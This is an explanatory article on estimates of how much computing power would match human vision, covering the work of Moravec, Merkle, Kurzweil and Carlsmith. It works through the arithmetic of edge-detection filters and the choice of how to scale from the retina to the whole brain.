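# How much computing power matches human vision: the estimates and why they differ

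## What is being estimated

Since the 1970s, researchers in robotics, computer science and neuroscience have tried to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to see as well as a person does. They give the answer in operations per second, and many then scale this up to estimate a figure for the whole brain. Estimates differ widely even for edge detection, one of the visual system's simplest jobs, which means finding the places in an image where light changes to dark. Published figures for edge detection in one eye range from about 10^9 to about 10^14 operations per second, a factor of 100,000.

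The low figure comes from the roboticist Moravec (1998), who explains in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* why he started with the retina, the layered nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina is a part of the brain that physiologists can reach and study even in living animals, and its function is straightforward compared with the rest of the brain. Robot vision programs also already did something similar, so an engineer could estimate how much computer time the retina's work would take, which nobody could do for memory or planning.

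### From the eye to the cortex

Light entering the eye falls on photoreceptors called rods, which work in dim light, and cones, which serve daylight and color vision. In *Human photoreceptor topography*, Curcio and colleagues (1990) mapped eight human retinas and found an average of 92 million rods and 4.6 million cones, with cone counts ranging from 4.08 to 5.29 million. Webvision, an online reference work on the retina, lists an older range of 110 to 125 million rods. By either count, an eye has about 100 million photoreceptors.

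The estimates try to measure the processing that happens next. Carver Mead, an engineer who built a silicon chip modeled on the retina, describes it in *Neural Hardware for Vision* (1987). The main signal runs from the receptors through the bipolar cells to the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Horizontal and amacrine cells spread sideways across this path. The receptors, or the interactions between them, take the logarithm of the light's intensity, which helps to separate the lighting of a scene from the objects in it. The horizontal cells average the light over a neighborhood, and the bipolar cells receive the difference between one receptor's signal and that average. The amacrine layer picks out change over time. The signals are analog, meaning that they vary smoothly, until the ganglion cells turn them into pulses.

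Many ganglion cells thus act as center-surround filters, which compare the light at a point with the light around it. They respond weakly to a blank wall and strongly to the edge of a door.

There are far fewer ganglion cells than receptors. *Topography of ganglion cells in human retina* (1990) puts the total at 0.7 to 1.5 million per eye, and Webvision gives counts of optic nerve fibres from about 565,000 to 1.2 million. About a million fibres therefore carry signals from 100 million receptors, but the ratio varies across the retina. *Mitochondrial Retinopathies* (2021), a medical review, describes up to 200 rods converging on a single fibre in the outer retina, while at the center of the fovea, the small spot of sharpest vision, there are almost as many fibres as cones. The anatomy can therefore justify either 10^8 or 10^6 as "the number of points in the image".

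The optic nerve leads to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, which sends signals on to V1, the first area of the visual cortex. V1 has far more neurons than the relay. *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* (2013) gives the relay 1 to 4 million neurons in a higher mammal and V1 100 million to a billion. *The Afferent Visual Pathway* (2013) puts human V1 at about 350 million. V1's neuron count can also be estimated from its volume. *Mammals Achieve Common Neural Coverage of Visual Scenes Using Distinct Sampling Behaviors* (2024) uses a surface of 1,470 square millimeters, a depth of 2.5 millimeters and a density of 150,000 neurons per cubic millimeter, which multiply to about 550 million (or twice that, if the surface is for only one hemisphere). The evidence does not support an estimate much more precise than several hundred million.

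The number of neurons in the visual cortex as a whole is harder to estimate. In an essay for the website Edge, Moravec put it at ten billion, which now looks too high. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a survey for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, cites a count of 86 billion neurons in the brain. About 69 billion of these are in the cerebellum, which is best known for helping to control movement, leaving some 17 billion for everything else. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (2013) assigns 22.9% of the cortex's grey matter to a zone at the back that includes V1 and many other visual areas; V1 alone accounts for 1.5%. If neurons were spread evenly through the grey matter, the zone would hold just under 4 billion. The real number for the visual cortex is probably larger, because neurons are denser toward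 the back of the brain and some visual areas lie outside the zone. Still, ten billion would be well over half of all the neurons outside the cerebellum, so several billion is a more defensible estimate.

### Operations of different sizes

Each author decides what to count as an operation in "operations per second." Moravec counted instructions, in millions per second (MIPS), and estimated that matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. An instruction is one step of a processor's program, such as multiplying two numbers, fetching a number from memory, or jumping to another part of the program.

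Other authors count multiplications. A digital filter multiplies the brightness of each point in a small patch by a weight and adds up the products. Multiplications used to be the slow part, so engineers often left the additions out of their counts. A count in FLOPs includes both. Carlsmith defines a FLOP as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. A filter that covers a patch of 25 points takes 25 multiplications and 24 additions, or 49 FLOPs. The same work takes more than a hundred instructions on a simple processor that has to fetch every number before using it.

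In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, the computer scientist Merkle (1989) thought that neither MIPS nor megaflops quite suited the brain. One unit he used instead was the analog addition, the sum of two smoothly varying quantities such as electric currents. Two currents add up simply by meeting in one wire, whereas a digital circuit needs many transistors to add two numbers. He also tried synapse operations (one each time a pulse reaches a junction between neurons) and the total distance that all nerve pulses together can travel in a second. He considered a synapse operation a lower-level event than an analog addition, so he was not surprised to find that the brain performs more synapse operations.

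People sometimes swap these units when they repeat the estimates. *What is the Computational Capacity of the Brain?*, a post by the machine-learning group Princeton LIPS, repeats Moravec's retina calculation but gives 10^8 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per image where he had 10^8 instructions. Swapping instructions for FLOPs probably changes an estimate by a factor of ten or less, which is small when the estimates span a factor of a hundred thousand. But there is no agreed way to convert synapse operations to FLOPs. A pulse at a synapse can be counted as one FLOP or a hundred, depending on how much of the synapse's chemistry seems to matter.

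A computer also needs more than speed. Carlsmith assumes ample memory and ample wiring to move data around, and warns that his figures therefore don't show which actual machines would be adequate. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so he had to generate the simulated anatomy again at every time step. The estimates usually cover only running compute, the operations per second that a finished system uses, and leave out training compute, the total operations used to produce the system by machine learning.

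### The multiplication behind most estimates

Most calculations for the eye have the same form:

operations per second = points processed × operations per point × number of filters × repetitions per second

To estimate the computing power of the whole brain, an author then multiplies by a scaling factor, which is the ratio of the whole brain to the part already estimated, measured by volume, number of neurons or something else.

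An imaginary eye has 1,000 points. At each point, two filters, one for fine detail and one for coarse, compare a patch of 25 points, which takes about 50 FLOPs per filter. Both filters run ten times a second, so the eye needs 1,000 × 50 × 2 × 10, or a million, FLOP/s. If the animal's brain is a thousand times as large as its retina and does about as much computation for its size, the brain needs 10^9 FLOP/s. An author who counts only multiplications would get half of each total.

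The terms in the product are simple, but the value of each is open to choice. Moravec assumed a million points, 100 instructions for each detection and ten repetitions per second, which gives 10^9 instructions per second. Merkle also assumed a million points, with 100 analog additions for each, but he used 100 repetitions per second and got 10^10 additions per second. Apart from their units, the two estimates differ only in the repetition rate.

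The retina has no frames, a point Mead emphasized. A television camera samples each point of the image every thirtieth of a second. In that time a moving animal can cross many points, so a computer using the camera must match the points in one frame to those in the next. Engineers used supercomputers for that problem. The retina avoids it by registering change continuously, before any sampling. A frame rate is therefore a property of the digital program, and whoever makes the estimate has to choose one that loses nothing important.

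### What it would mean to match vision

A computer could match human vision by performing visual tasks, such as reading road signs, finding keys in a drawer and telling faces apart, as well as a person does. This sense of matching is the closest to Carlsmith's question. Only the inputs and outputs count, so the computer can use any method.

Requiring a program to reproduce the output of a piece of tissue is a different demand. Given the same image as a retina, the program would have to produce the same pulses, fibre by fibre. Some of that detail may contribute nothing to a person's sight, but the program would still have to compute it. Such a match can be partial. Mead's chip, which had a 48 by 48 array of light-sensitive points and about 100,000 transistors, computed logarithms, local averages and changes over time much as a retina does. But it had no equivalent of the mechanism that reduces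 the response to a moving spot when its surroundings are also moving, so that leaves blowing in the wind do not swamp everything else. Whether the chip matched the retina depends on how much of the retina's output it was required to reproduce.

One can also ask for a simulation of the cells, in which the computer represents every neuron and updates its state from moment to moment. Moravec instead estimated the computing power needed by efficient programs that do the combined job of hundreds or thousands of neurons. His total for the whole brain, divided among the 100 billion neurons he thought it had, is 1,000 instructions per second for each. He thought that was probably too little to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. In the Edge essay, he wrote that simulating each neuron takes more computing power, "maybe a lot", because it rules out shortcuts that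 work across many cells. But programmers would not have to find those shortcuts, since with good models of neurons and a wiring diagram they could simply run the network.

The extra computation needed to simulate a system's parts is easier to see with a machine whose workings are known. Carlsmith imagines someone who finds a V100, a graphics chip used for AI, and does not understand it. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high, and examining the transistors alone would not reveal the error. Programmers have actually simulated the 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, transistor by transistor. On a computer with a clock about a thousand times faster than the original's, the simulated chip ran at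 a thousandth of its proper speed.

Carlsmith groups the published estimates by method. The functional method starts with the computing power used by a program that does the same job as one part of the brain, then scales it up. The mechanistic method estimates the computing power needed to model neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce the brain's performance. Users of both methods usually want to know about task performance, but they estimate the computing power for a piece of tissue or a population of cells and hope this is an adequate proxy.

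### Enough, and the least that would do

Carlsmith explains that evidence from the brain can establish, at best, that some number of FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, which may be very hard to write. He compares this to a town that wants a bridge when the only one nearby contains 100,000 bricks. The town can conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, but it can't tell whether 60,000 would be. If the old bridge were steel, nobody could say how many bricks are "equivalent" to it without first saying what the equivalence is for. He thinks the phrase "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" is undefined in the same way.

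It is much easier to show that an amount of computing power is enough than that it is necessary. One working program shows that an amount is enough, but proving it necessary would require ruling out every program that uses less, including those that nobody has written yet. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of the brain's resources. If he is right, a good estimate of what the brain does would also be close to the minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

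An estimate of how much computing power is enough also has to specify the task. Moravec's 10^9 instructions per second are enough for a million edge or motion detections ten times a second, because robot vision programs of the 1990s used about 100 instructions for each detection. They are enough to match a retina only if the retina's work takes no more computation than these detections, but Mead described a retina that also computes logarithms and makes local adjustments. The figure could therefore be too low for the retina even if it is higher than edge detection requires.

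## Counting the arithmetic of edge detection

The highest estimate for edge detection in one eye, about 10^14 operations per second, comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990). Kurzweil counted the operations needed for a method that David Marr, Tomaso Poggio and Ellen Hildreth developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1980, both as an algorithm for computers and as a theory of what the retina and the first stages of the cortex do. The method smooths the image, takes its second derivative, and marks where the result crosses zero.

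### From brightness to zero crossings

The first derivative of brightness, its rate of change along a row of pixels, peaks at an edge in the image. The second derivative measures how that rate changes. Going from dark to light, it is positive before the edge and negative after it, so it crosses zero at the edge. A program can find the crossing by looking for two neighboring pixels where the second derivative has opposite signs.

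In *Edge Detection*, Hildreth (1985) gives two reasons for smoothing an image before taking derivatives. First, a camera adds small variations in brightness that correspond to nothing in the scene, and taking derivatives exaggerates them. Second, the amount of smoothing determines the size of the features that the program finds. In her example of a leopard's coat, the changes in brightness may outline single hairs at a fine resolution but only the spots at a coarser one.

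The steps are easy to follow on a row of ten pixels, in which the left half has a brightness of 10 and the right half 50. To smooth the row, the program replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbor's. To get the second derivative, it adds a pixel's two smoothed neighbors and subtracts twice the smoothed pixel itself. (At the ends, the row continues with the same brightness.)

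| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Smoothed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second derivative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sign changes between pixels 5 and 6, where the brightness jumps. A program can also do both steps at once by multiplying five neighboring pixels by 1, 0, −2, 0 and 1, adding the products and dividing by four. At pixel 5 this gives (10 − 20 + 50) / 4, or 10, as before. Sliding a filter like this across an image to get a weighted sum at every position is called convolution.

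In *Theory of Edge Detection*, Marr and Hildreth (1980) smoothed the image with a weighted average whose weights follow a Gaussian, or bell curve, of width σ. They wanted the average to use only nearby points, because a shadow, a scratch or an object's outline is in one place in the image. They also wanted it to keep only a limited range of scales. These aims conflict, and the Gaussian is the best compromise between them.

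In a full image, an edge can run in any direction. A program could take second derivatives in many directions and keep the one that fits best, but Marr and Hildreth considered convolutions "relatively expensive" and wanted to do only one. They used the Laplacian, which is the sum of the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. It is the only second-order derivative that gives the same answer however the image is turned. Applied to the Gaussian, it yields the Laplacian of Gaussian:

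∇²G(r) = −(1 / πσ⁴) × (1 − r² / 2σ²) × e^(−r² / 2σ²)

Here r is the distance from the center of the filter. The weights are negative out to about 1.4σ and positive beyond that. By 4σ they have shrunk to less than 0.3% of the central weight. The weights add up to zero, so an evenly lit patch produces no response.

The Laplacian of Gaussian is a center-surround filter, which is why this formula from computer vision came to matter for estimates about the eye. It is very close to the filter physiologists had described in the retina, a narrow Gaussian minus a broad one. Poggio (1981), in *Marr's Approach to Vision*, thought it "not too unreasonable" to propose that ganglion cells and the relay behind them carry out the filtering, and that some cells in the cortex then mark the zero crossings. If he was right, the number of operations needed to compute the filter is also the number a computer would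 need to do that part of the retina's work.

A theorem by B. F. Logan shows that a one-dimensional signal can be rebuilt from its zero crossings alone, except for its overall strength, if its frequencies span less than one octave. Poggio acknowledged that the theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because images have two dimensions and the Laplacian of Gaussian lets through about 1.2 octaves. For images, he relied on an empirical result from Keith Nishihara, who had rebuilt filtered natural images fairly well from their zero crossings and the slopes at those crossings.

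A drawback of using a single filter for all directions is that the zero crossing moves to one side of an edge if brightness varies unevenly along it. In 1985 Hildreth still thought it unclear whether a single filter was better than a set of directional ones, which locate edges more accurately but need more computation.

### Why the cost grows with the square of the width

A filter n pixels wide and n pixels high has n² weights. A program that applies the filter directly does n² multiplications for each pixel of the result, so an image of N by N pixels takes N² × n² multiplications.

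Marr and Hildreth illustrated their smoothing on an image of 320 by 320 pixels, with σ set to 4 pixels and then to 8. A Laplacian of Gaussian that extends 4σ to each side of its central pixel is 33 pixels wide in the first case and 65 in the second. The first filter takes 1,089 multiplications per pixel, or 112 million for the image. The second takes 4,225 per pixel, or 433 million. Marking the zero crossings afterwards takes only a few comparisons per pixel, so filtering accounts for almost all of the computation.

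Resolution has an even stronger effect. Doubling the number of pixels in each direction gives an image four times as many pixels. A filter that covers the same part of the scene also needs four times as many weights, so applying it at every pixel takes sixteen times as much arithmetic.

One filter also isn't enough, since a scene contains both hairs and spots. Grimson's *A Computer Implementation of a Theory of Human Stereo Vision* describes a program that judges depth by comparing the views from two eyes, and it filters each image with masks of four sizes. In *Zero-Crossings and Spatiotemporal Interpretation in Vision*, Poggio, Nielsen and Nishihara put the number in human vision at about five.

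### Kurzweil's hundred trillion multiplications

Kurzweil's calculation for one eye multiplies these quantities together:

10,000 × 10,000 pixels × 100 × 100 multiplications per pixel × 3 filters × 30 images per second

The product is 9 × 10^13, or about 10^14 multiplications per second. Kurzweil compared this to a billion personal computers of the day, which works out to about 100,000 per second each. His image has 10^8 pixels, about the number of photoreceptors in the eye.

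Three notes in Kurzweil's book (12, 13 and 15) cite Poggio's *Vision by Man and Machine* (1984), which MIT issued as AI Memo 776 in March of that year and Scientific American published in April. The abstract discusses what robot designers and brain researchers can learn from each other, with vision as the best-developed case. Scientific American summarized the article as a study of stereo vision that guides research on both animals and computers. Neither the abstract nor the summary contains a count of operations. The citations link Kurzweil's discussion to Poggio's work, but they don't justify attributing the total of 10^14 to Poggio rather than Kurzweil.

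Kurzweil gave a much lower figure, 60 billion multiplications, for a machine processing an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If that covers one second at 30 images per second, it comes to 2,000 multiplications per pixel in each image, compared with the 30,000 he allowed for the eye. Three filters of about 26 by 26 pixels would take about 2,000. The machine's image has a hundredth as many pixels as the eye's, so applying the eye's filters of 100 by 100 pixels to it would take 900 billion multiplications per second. If the filters shrank along with the image, to 10 by 10, the total would be 9 billion. Filter width alone therefore changes the estimate for the same camera by a factor of 100.

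The book makes a more important claim, that any adequate algorithm would need a comparable amount of computation, but several methods that needed much less were available for this kind of filtering when Kurzweil published it. If the claim were true, the figure of 10^14 would stand whether or not the eye uses a Laplacian of Gaussian, and even if programmers later found better methods. Other people in the field also thought that early vision took an enormous amount of computation. In *Parallel Networks for Machine Vision*, Horn called the computation "prodigious" and reported a long-standing belief that only parallel machines, which do many operations at once, would manage it in a reasonable time. But a problem can take a lot of computation with the methods in use and still have solutions that take much less.

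### The same edges for less arithmetic

The simplest way to reduce the arithmetic is to split the filter into one-dimensional passes. Suppose a program smooths an image with a 3-by-3 filter whose rows are 1, 2, 1; 2, 4, 2; and 1, 2, 1. Each weight is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, both taken from the list 1, 2, 1. The program can therefore apply 1, 2, 1 along every row and then down every column of the result, which gives the same answer with six multiplications per pixel instead of nine. A 100-by-100 filter that splits the same way takes 200 multiplications per pixel instead of 10,000.

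A Gaussian splits in this way. The Laplacian of Gaussian doesn't quite, but it is the sum of two filters that do: one takes the second derivative horizontally and smooths vertically, and the other does the reverse. Each needs two passes of 100 multiplications, so the total is 400 per pixel. With Kurzweil's other numbers unchanged, the eye needs

10,000 × 10,000 × 400 × 3 × 30 = 3.6 × 10^12 multiplications per second,

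which is a twenty-fifth of his figure. Nobody can object that the cheaper algorithm is inadequate, because apart from rounding errors it produces the same output. This is already enough to refute the claim that every adequate algorithm costs about as much as the direct one, unless "comparable" stretches to a factor of 25.

Shrinking the image reduces the arithmetic further. A wide filter smooths away fine detail, so computing its output at every pixel of a sharp image is wasteful. Chen, Huertas and Medioni (1987), in *Fast Convolution with Laplacian-of-Gaussian Masks*, used the fact that a wide Laplacian of Gaussian is equivalent to a Gaussian followed by a narrower Laplacian of Gaussian. Their program smooths the image with the Gaussian, reduces its resolution, and applies the narrow filter to the smaller image. The smoothing has already removed the detail that the smaller image can't hold,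 so reducing the resolution loses no information that the final filter needs. A wider filter leaves less detail, which lets the program shrink the image further. Computing time therefore goes down as σ goes up, a result they called paradoxical.

An image pyramid applies this idea repeatedly. The program smooths the image and keeps every second pixel in each direction, then repeats both steps on the result to build a stack of smaller and smaller copies. It can find coarse edges in the small copies and return to the larger ones only where it needs a more exact position. For a filter 100 pixels wide, three rounds of shrinking are reasonable. Smoothing with five weights along the rows and five down the columns takes 10 multiplications per pixel. The second round works on a quarter as many pixels and the third on a sixteenth, so all three take about 13 multiplications per original pixel. The final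 image has one sixty-fourth of the original pixels, and the filter is now only about 13 pixels wide. Applying it directly takes 169 multiplications at each remaining pixel, which adds fewer than three per original pixel. The total is about 16 multiplications per original pixel, compared with Kurzweil's 10,000. The output is slightly approximate, and a program that needs a value at every original pixel has to interpolate.

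A program can even do nearly all of the work without multiplying. To average 100 neighboring pixels with equal weights, it can keep a running total. When the window moves over by one pixel, the program adds the pixel that enters and subtracts the one that leaves. This takes two additions, counting the subtraction as one, however wide the window is. Repeating the average three times approximates a Gaussian well. Subtracting one such approximation from another of a different width makes a center-surround filter. The whole filter takes about 25 additions per pixel, plus a multiplication or two to set the scale.

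Applied to Kurzweil's image, with his three filters and 30 images per second, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Operations per pixel for each filter | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Direct filter, 100 by 100 | 10,000 multiplications | 9 × 10^13 |
| One-dimensional passes | 400 multiplications | 3.6 × 10^12 |
| Running totals | about 25 additions | about 2 × 10^11 |
| Shrinking the image three times | about 16 multiplications | about 1.4 × 10^11 |

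The table counts only the main operation in each method. Including additions would roughly double the counts in the rows that list multiplications, which is small compared with the more than 600-fold range. Counting only multiplications can also mislead. The weights of a Laplacian of Gaussian are symmetrical, so a program can add up all the pixels that share a weight before multiplying. For a 100 by 100 filter, this reduces the direct method from 10,000 multiplications per pixel to at most 1,275, one for each different weight, but it needs almost as many additions as before.

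The size of the image limits how far the computation can be reduced. A program that uses the whole image has to read 10^8 pixels 30 times a second, which is 3 × 10^9 reads per second before it does any arithmetic. This limit is 30,000 times lower than Kurzweil's figure, and the pyramid comes within a factor of 50 of it.

Edge detection is a small part of seeing, as a defender of Kurzweil could point out. Hildreth called the detection of changes in brightness a "meager step" towards recovering the objects in a scene. In Marr's theory two more stages follow, one for the depth and slant of visible surfaces and one for the shapes of solid objects. Those stages may well take 10^14 operations per second or more, but the multiplication in Kurzweil's book has no term for them, so it can't be evidence of how much computation they need.

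### An eye that is sharp only in the middle

Kurzweil's formula also treats the eye's image as equally sharp throughout. A real eye sees sharply only around the fovea, and its roughly one million optic nerve fibres carry far fewer signals than the 10^8 filtered values that his calculation produces for each of three filters.

To match the signals that leave the eye, a program needs to compute a filter's output only where there is a ganglion cell. Each cell has a receptive field (the patch of the image to which it responds) of one size, so the factor of three for different filters is also unnecessary. Even if every cell needs the full 10,000 multiplications 30 times a second, the total is 10^6 × 10,000 × 30, or 3 × 10^11 multiplications per second. That is 300 times less than Kurzweil's figure, even with the least efficient way of applying the filter.

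As in the eye, the masks in Grimson's stereo program get larger with distance from the center of gaze. Small masks cover the middle, where the image is sharp. Farther out the masks are wide, but they are also widely spaced, and a program can run them on a shrunken copy of the image.

The savings from uneven resolution and from more efficient algorithms don't simply multiply. One-dimensional passes save work because neighboring pixels share results. The sum along one stretch of a row is used for all the pixels above and below it. A program that needs answers at only one point in a hundred wastes much of that shared work. Shrinking the image combines better with uneven resolution, because the small copies are already the right size for the outer parts of the visual field. Moravec's allowance of 100 instructions for each of a million points is far below Kurzweil's 30,000 multiplications for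 each of a hundred million, but it is in the range that a program that combines the two could reach.

### Filtering with resistors

The silicon retina that Mead built with his student Misha Mahowald smooths images without any arithmetic of this kind. The physics is simplest in one dimension, and *Real-time motion detection using an analog VLSI zero-crossing chip* (Bair and Koch, 1991) describes a one-dimensional chip designed to find zero crossings. Bair and Koch used Mead's laboratory and some of his circuits.

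The chip has a line of 64 light sensors, each producing a voltage that varies with the logarithm of the light. The sensors feed a chain of resistors. Current flows along the chain from bright points to dark ones, and the voltages settle almost at once into a smoothed image, in which each point is a weighted average of its surroundings. A second chain with a different resistance smooths the same image by a different amount. Amplifiers subtract one smoothed image from the other, which makes a center-surround filter. Simple logic circuits then compare neighboring points and mark an edge wherever the sign of the difference changes steeply enough.

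The weights follow a pair of falling exponential curves instead of a Gaussian, giving the filter a pointed shape that Bair and Koch compare to a witch's hat. In simulations with camera images, this changed the zero crossings only slightly. The chip followed two fingers waved a meter in front of its lens with no visible delay. It responded to a new edge in about a ten-thousandth of a second in bright indoor light and about a hundredth of a second in a dark room. An ordinary microprocessor running at 12.5 million clock cycles per second read the edges just over 320 times a second and calculated their speed.

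The chip was less precise than a digital program because small manufacturing flaws shifted its voltages by a substantial fraction of the signal. In low light or at low contrast it reported edges that weren't there, and in very dim light it found none. It also had only one row of sensors, which was enough to show that the principle works, but a two-dimensional image needs a grid of resistors like the one in the silicon retina.

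The number of operations per second needed to match such a chip depends on how a program does the smoothing. If it computed both smoothings directly, with every sensor contributing to every point, it would do 64 × 64 × 2 multiplications for each reading, or about 2.6 million per second at 320 readings per second. The microprocessor attached to the chip would have had fewer than five clock cycles for each multiplication. But a program can also produce exponential weights by sweeping along the row once in each direction, keeping a running total that decays at each point. That takes two multiplications per point for each smoothing, or about 82,000 per second. The two estimates for the same chip differ by a factor of 32, and the gap would be larger for a wider image.

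## Scaling up from the retina to the brain

Moravec estimated the computing power of the whole brain by estimating how many instructions a computer would need to do the retina's job, then multiplying by the size of the brain relative to the retina. The instruction count came from programs that roboticists had written and timed. The multiplication assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as the retina does, which is much harder to check. Between 1988 and 1998 Moravec changed how he measured size, and his estimate for the brain rose tenfold while his estimate for the retina stayed the same.

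### A hundred instructions for an edge

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, estimates that matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. He treats each of the million fibres in the optic nerve as carrying the result of one detection, either of an edge or of motion. Each detection takes about 100 instructions and is repeated ten times a second.

Moravec didn't itemize the 100 instructions, but his earlier essay *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) shows the kind of program he had in mind. It describes a simple center-surround filter, which subtracts the average brightness of the surrounding area from each pixel. A tightly hand-coded version took at least ten seconds to process a 256 by 256 pixel picture on a PDP-10, the mainframe that many AI laboratories used. That machine ran about a million instructions per second, so the filter took about ten million instructions for 65,536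 pixels, or roughly 150 per pixel.

Moravec gave different figures for the number of instructions needed per detection. In *Rise of the Robots*, he estimated "at least 100" for efficient software, citing his long experience with robot vision. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he raised the figure to "a few hundred" and put the retina's total at over 1,000 MIPS. At 300 instructions per detection, the total would be 3,000 MIPS.

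How well someone writes the program matters more. In the 1976 essay, Moravec guessed that the same algorithms would need 10 to 100 times as many computers if written in interpreted Lisp, which was convenient for AI research but slow. Circuits built specially for the job would need far fewer parts than general-purpose computers. So the figure of 100 describes good machine code on an ordinary processor.

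The repetition rate is also uncertain. Carlsmith traces the ten images per second to the rate at which separate images start to look like continuous motion. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec acknowledged that people can detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. Running every detection at that rate would raise the estimate for the retina to 5,000 MIPS. In 1976 he had avoided this increase by supposing that special operators detect flicker, so the rest of the retina's work could run at the slower rate.

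### From 10^12 to 10^14

Moravec's first estimate for the whole brain, about 10^12 operations per second, was not based on the retina. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he got it by comparing the number of switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits, and that he first wrote it up in 1974.

In his 1976 essay, Moravec compared the brain with a PDP-10 computer by how much new information each could produce per second. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not firing and can change about once per millisecond, so the brain can produce up to 40 × 10^12 bits per second. In one microsecond, a PDP-10 could execute one of 2^5 instructions, using one of 2^4 accumulators (fast storage slots in the processor) and one of 2^18 memory locations. That is 2^27 possibilities, or 27 bits per microsecond and 27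 million bits per second. The brain's rate is therefore equal to that of about 1.5 million PDP-10s. Moravec rounded this to a million, which at a million instructions per second each comes to 10^12 instructions per second.

This method measures how many states a system could reach, not how much useful work it does. Moravec noticed that many sequences of instructions give the same result when reordered. Correcting for this reduced the PDP-10's rate to 8.5 million bits per second, and dividing the brain's rate by that figure would give almost five million PDP-10s. He made no similar correction for the brain, although its neurons also can't all change state independently every millisecond.

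In the same essay, Moravec made a separate estimate for vision, using a method much closer to his later one. He took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation to the image. If each layer applies one operation to a million points ten times a second, the visual system filters a million-pixel image 10,000 times a second. A PDP-10 would have needed 160 seconds to filter the image once, so matching the visual system would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. Moravec reduced this to 100,000 because a computer could skip operations that a particular part of a picture didn't need. A single layer in this calculation takes 1.6 × 10^9 instructions per second, close to the figure he later gave for the retina.

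In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the estimate for *Mind Children*, starting from what the retina was known to do. He arrived at 10^9 operations per second for the retina and 10^13 for the brain. He repeated these figures in *The Universal Robot*, where he compared the retina to one Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the time, and the brain to ten thousand of them.

In his 2004 account, Moravec says he scaled from the retina to the brain by neuron count. But in 1998 he put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would give 10^12. Getting a ratio of 10,000 requires either a trillion neurons in the brain or some allowance for neuron size. Carlsmith quotes a remark from the 1988 book that retinal neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average, so Moravec may already have been making such an allowance.

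In his next book, *Robot*, he scaled by volume instead of neuron count, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain's volume, 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times the retina's, which raised the estimate to 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

### Merkle's version

Merkle made a similar calculation in 1989, but used 100 analog additions instead of Moravec's 100 instructions, and 100 repetitions a second instead of ten. This gave him 10^10 additions per second for the retina.

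To scale up, he divided the number of neurons in the brain by the number in the retina. His sources put the brain's total anywhere from 10^10 to 10^12, and the retina's at 10^8. The brain is then 100 to 10,000 times as large, and its computing power is 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. With the more recent count of 86 billion neurons the ratio is 860, which puts Merkle's estimate at just under 10^13. (His other methods, which used synapses and energy, gave higher figures.)

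Merkle thought his result agreed well with Moravec's, but the two estimates are not independent. He credited the 100 additions and the 100 repetitions to a private communication from Tom Binford, a computer vision researcher at Stanford. Moravec had thanked Binford in his 1976 essay, and Merkle thanked both Binford and Moravec for comments on his article. The agreement shows that people who worked on computer vision had similar ideas about how much computation a center-surround filter takes. It adds little evidence about the brain, since both Merkle and Moravec assumed that the retina is typical of the brain.

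### What to scale by

Carlsmith took Moravec's 10^9 for the retina and scaled it up in several ways:

| Basis for scaling | Brain divided by retina | Whole brain, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Energy use | about 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Number of synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

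The full range is 10^12 to 10^15, so the choice of scaling factor alone can change the answer a thousandfold.

The estimates differ partly because they use different figures for the retina's size and weight. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec describes the retina as about two centimeters across and half a millimeter thick. He counts only the tenth of a millimeter that holds the image-processing circuitry, because light-sensing cells make up most of the rest. By his figures, that circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and the brain weighs 75,000 times as much, which he rounds up to 100,000. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whom Carlsmith cites, gives the retina an area of 2,500 square millimeters, about eight times Moravec's, and a thickness of 0.16 millimeters. By Sarpeshkar's figures, the retina weighs 0.4 grams and the brain is only about 4,000 times as heavy.

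Neuron counts have a similar problem. Moravec's count of 100 million neurons in the retina includes the photoreceptors, but his figure for the retina's weight leaves them out. Without them, the retina has tens of millions of neurons, and the ratio of brain neurons to retinal neurons rises from about 1,000 to several thousand. The synapse count is the least certain. Carlsmith found a figure of about a billion synapses in the retina but couldn't tell where it came from.

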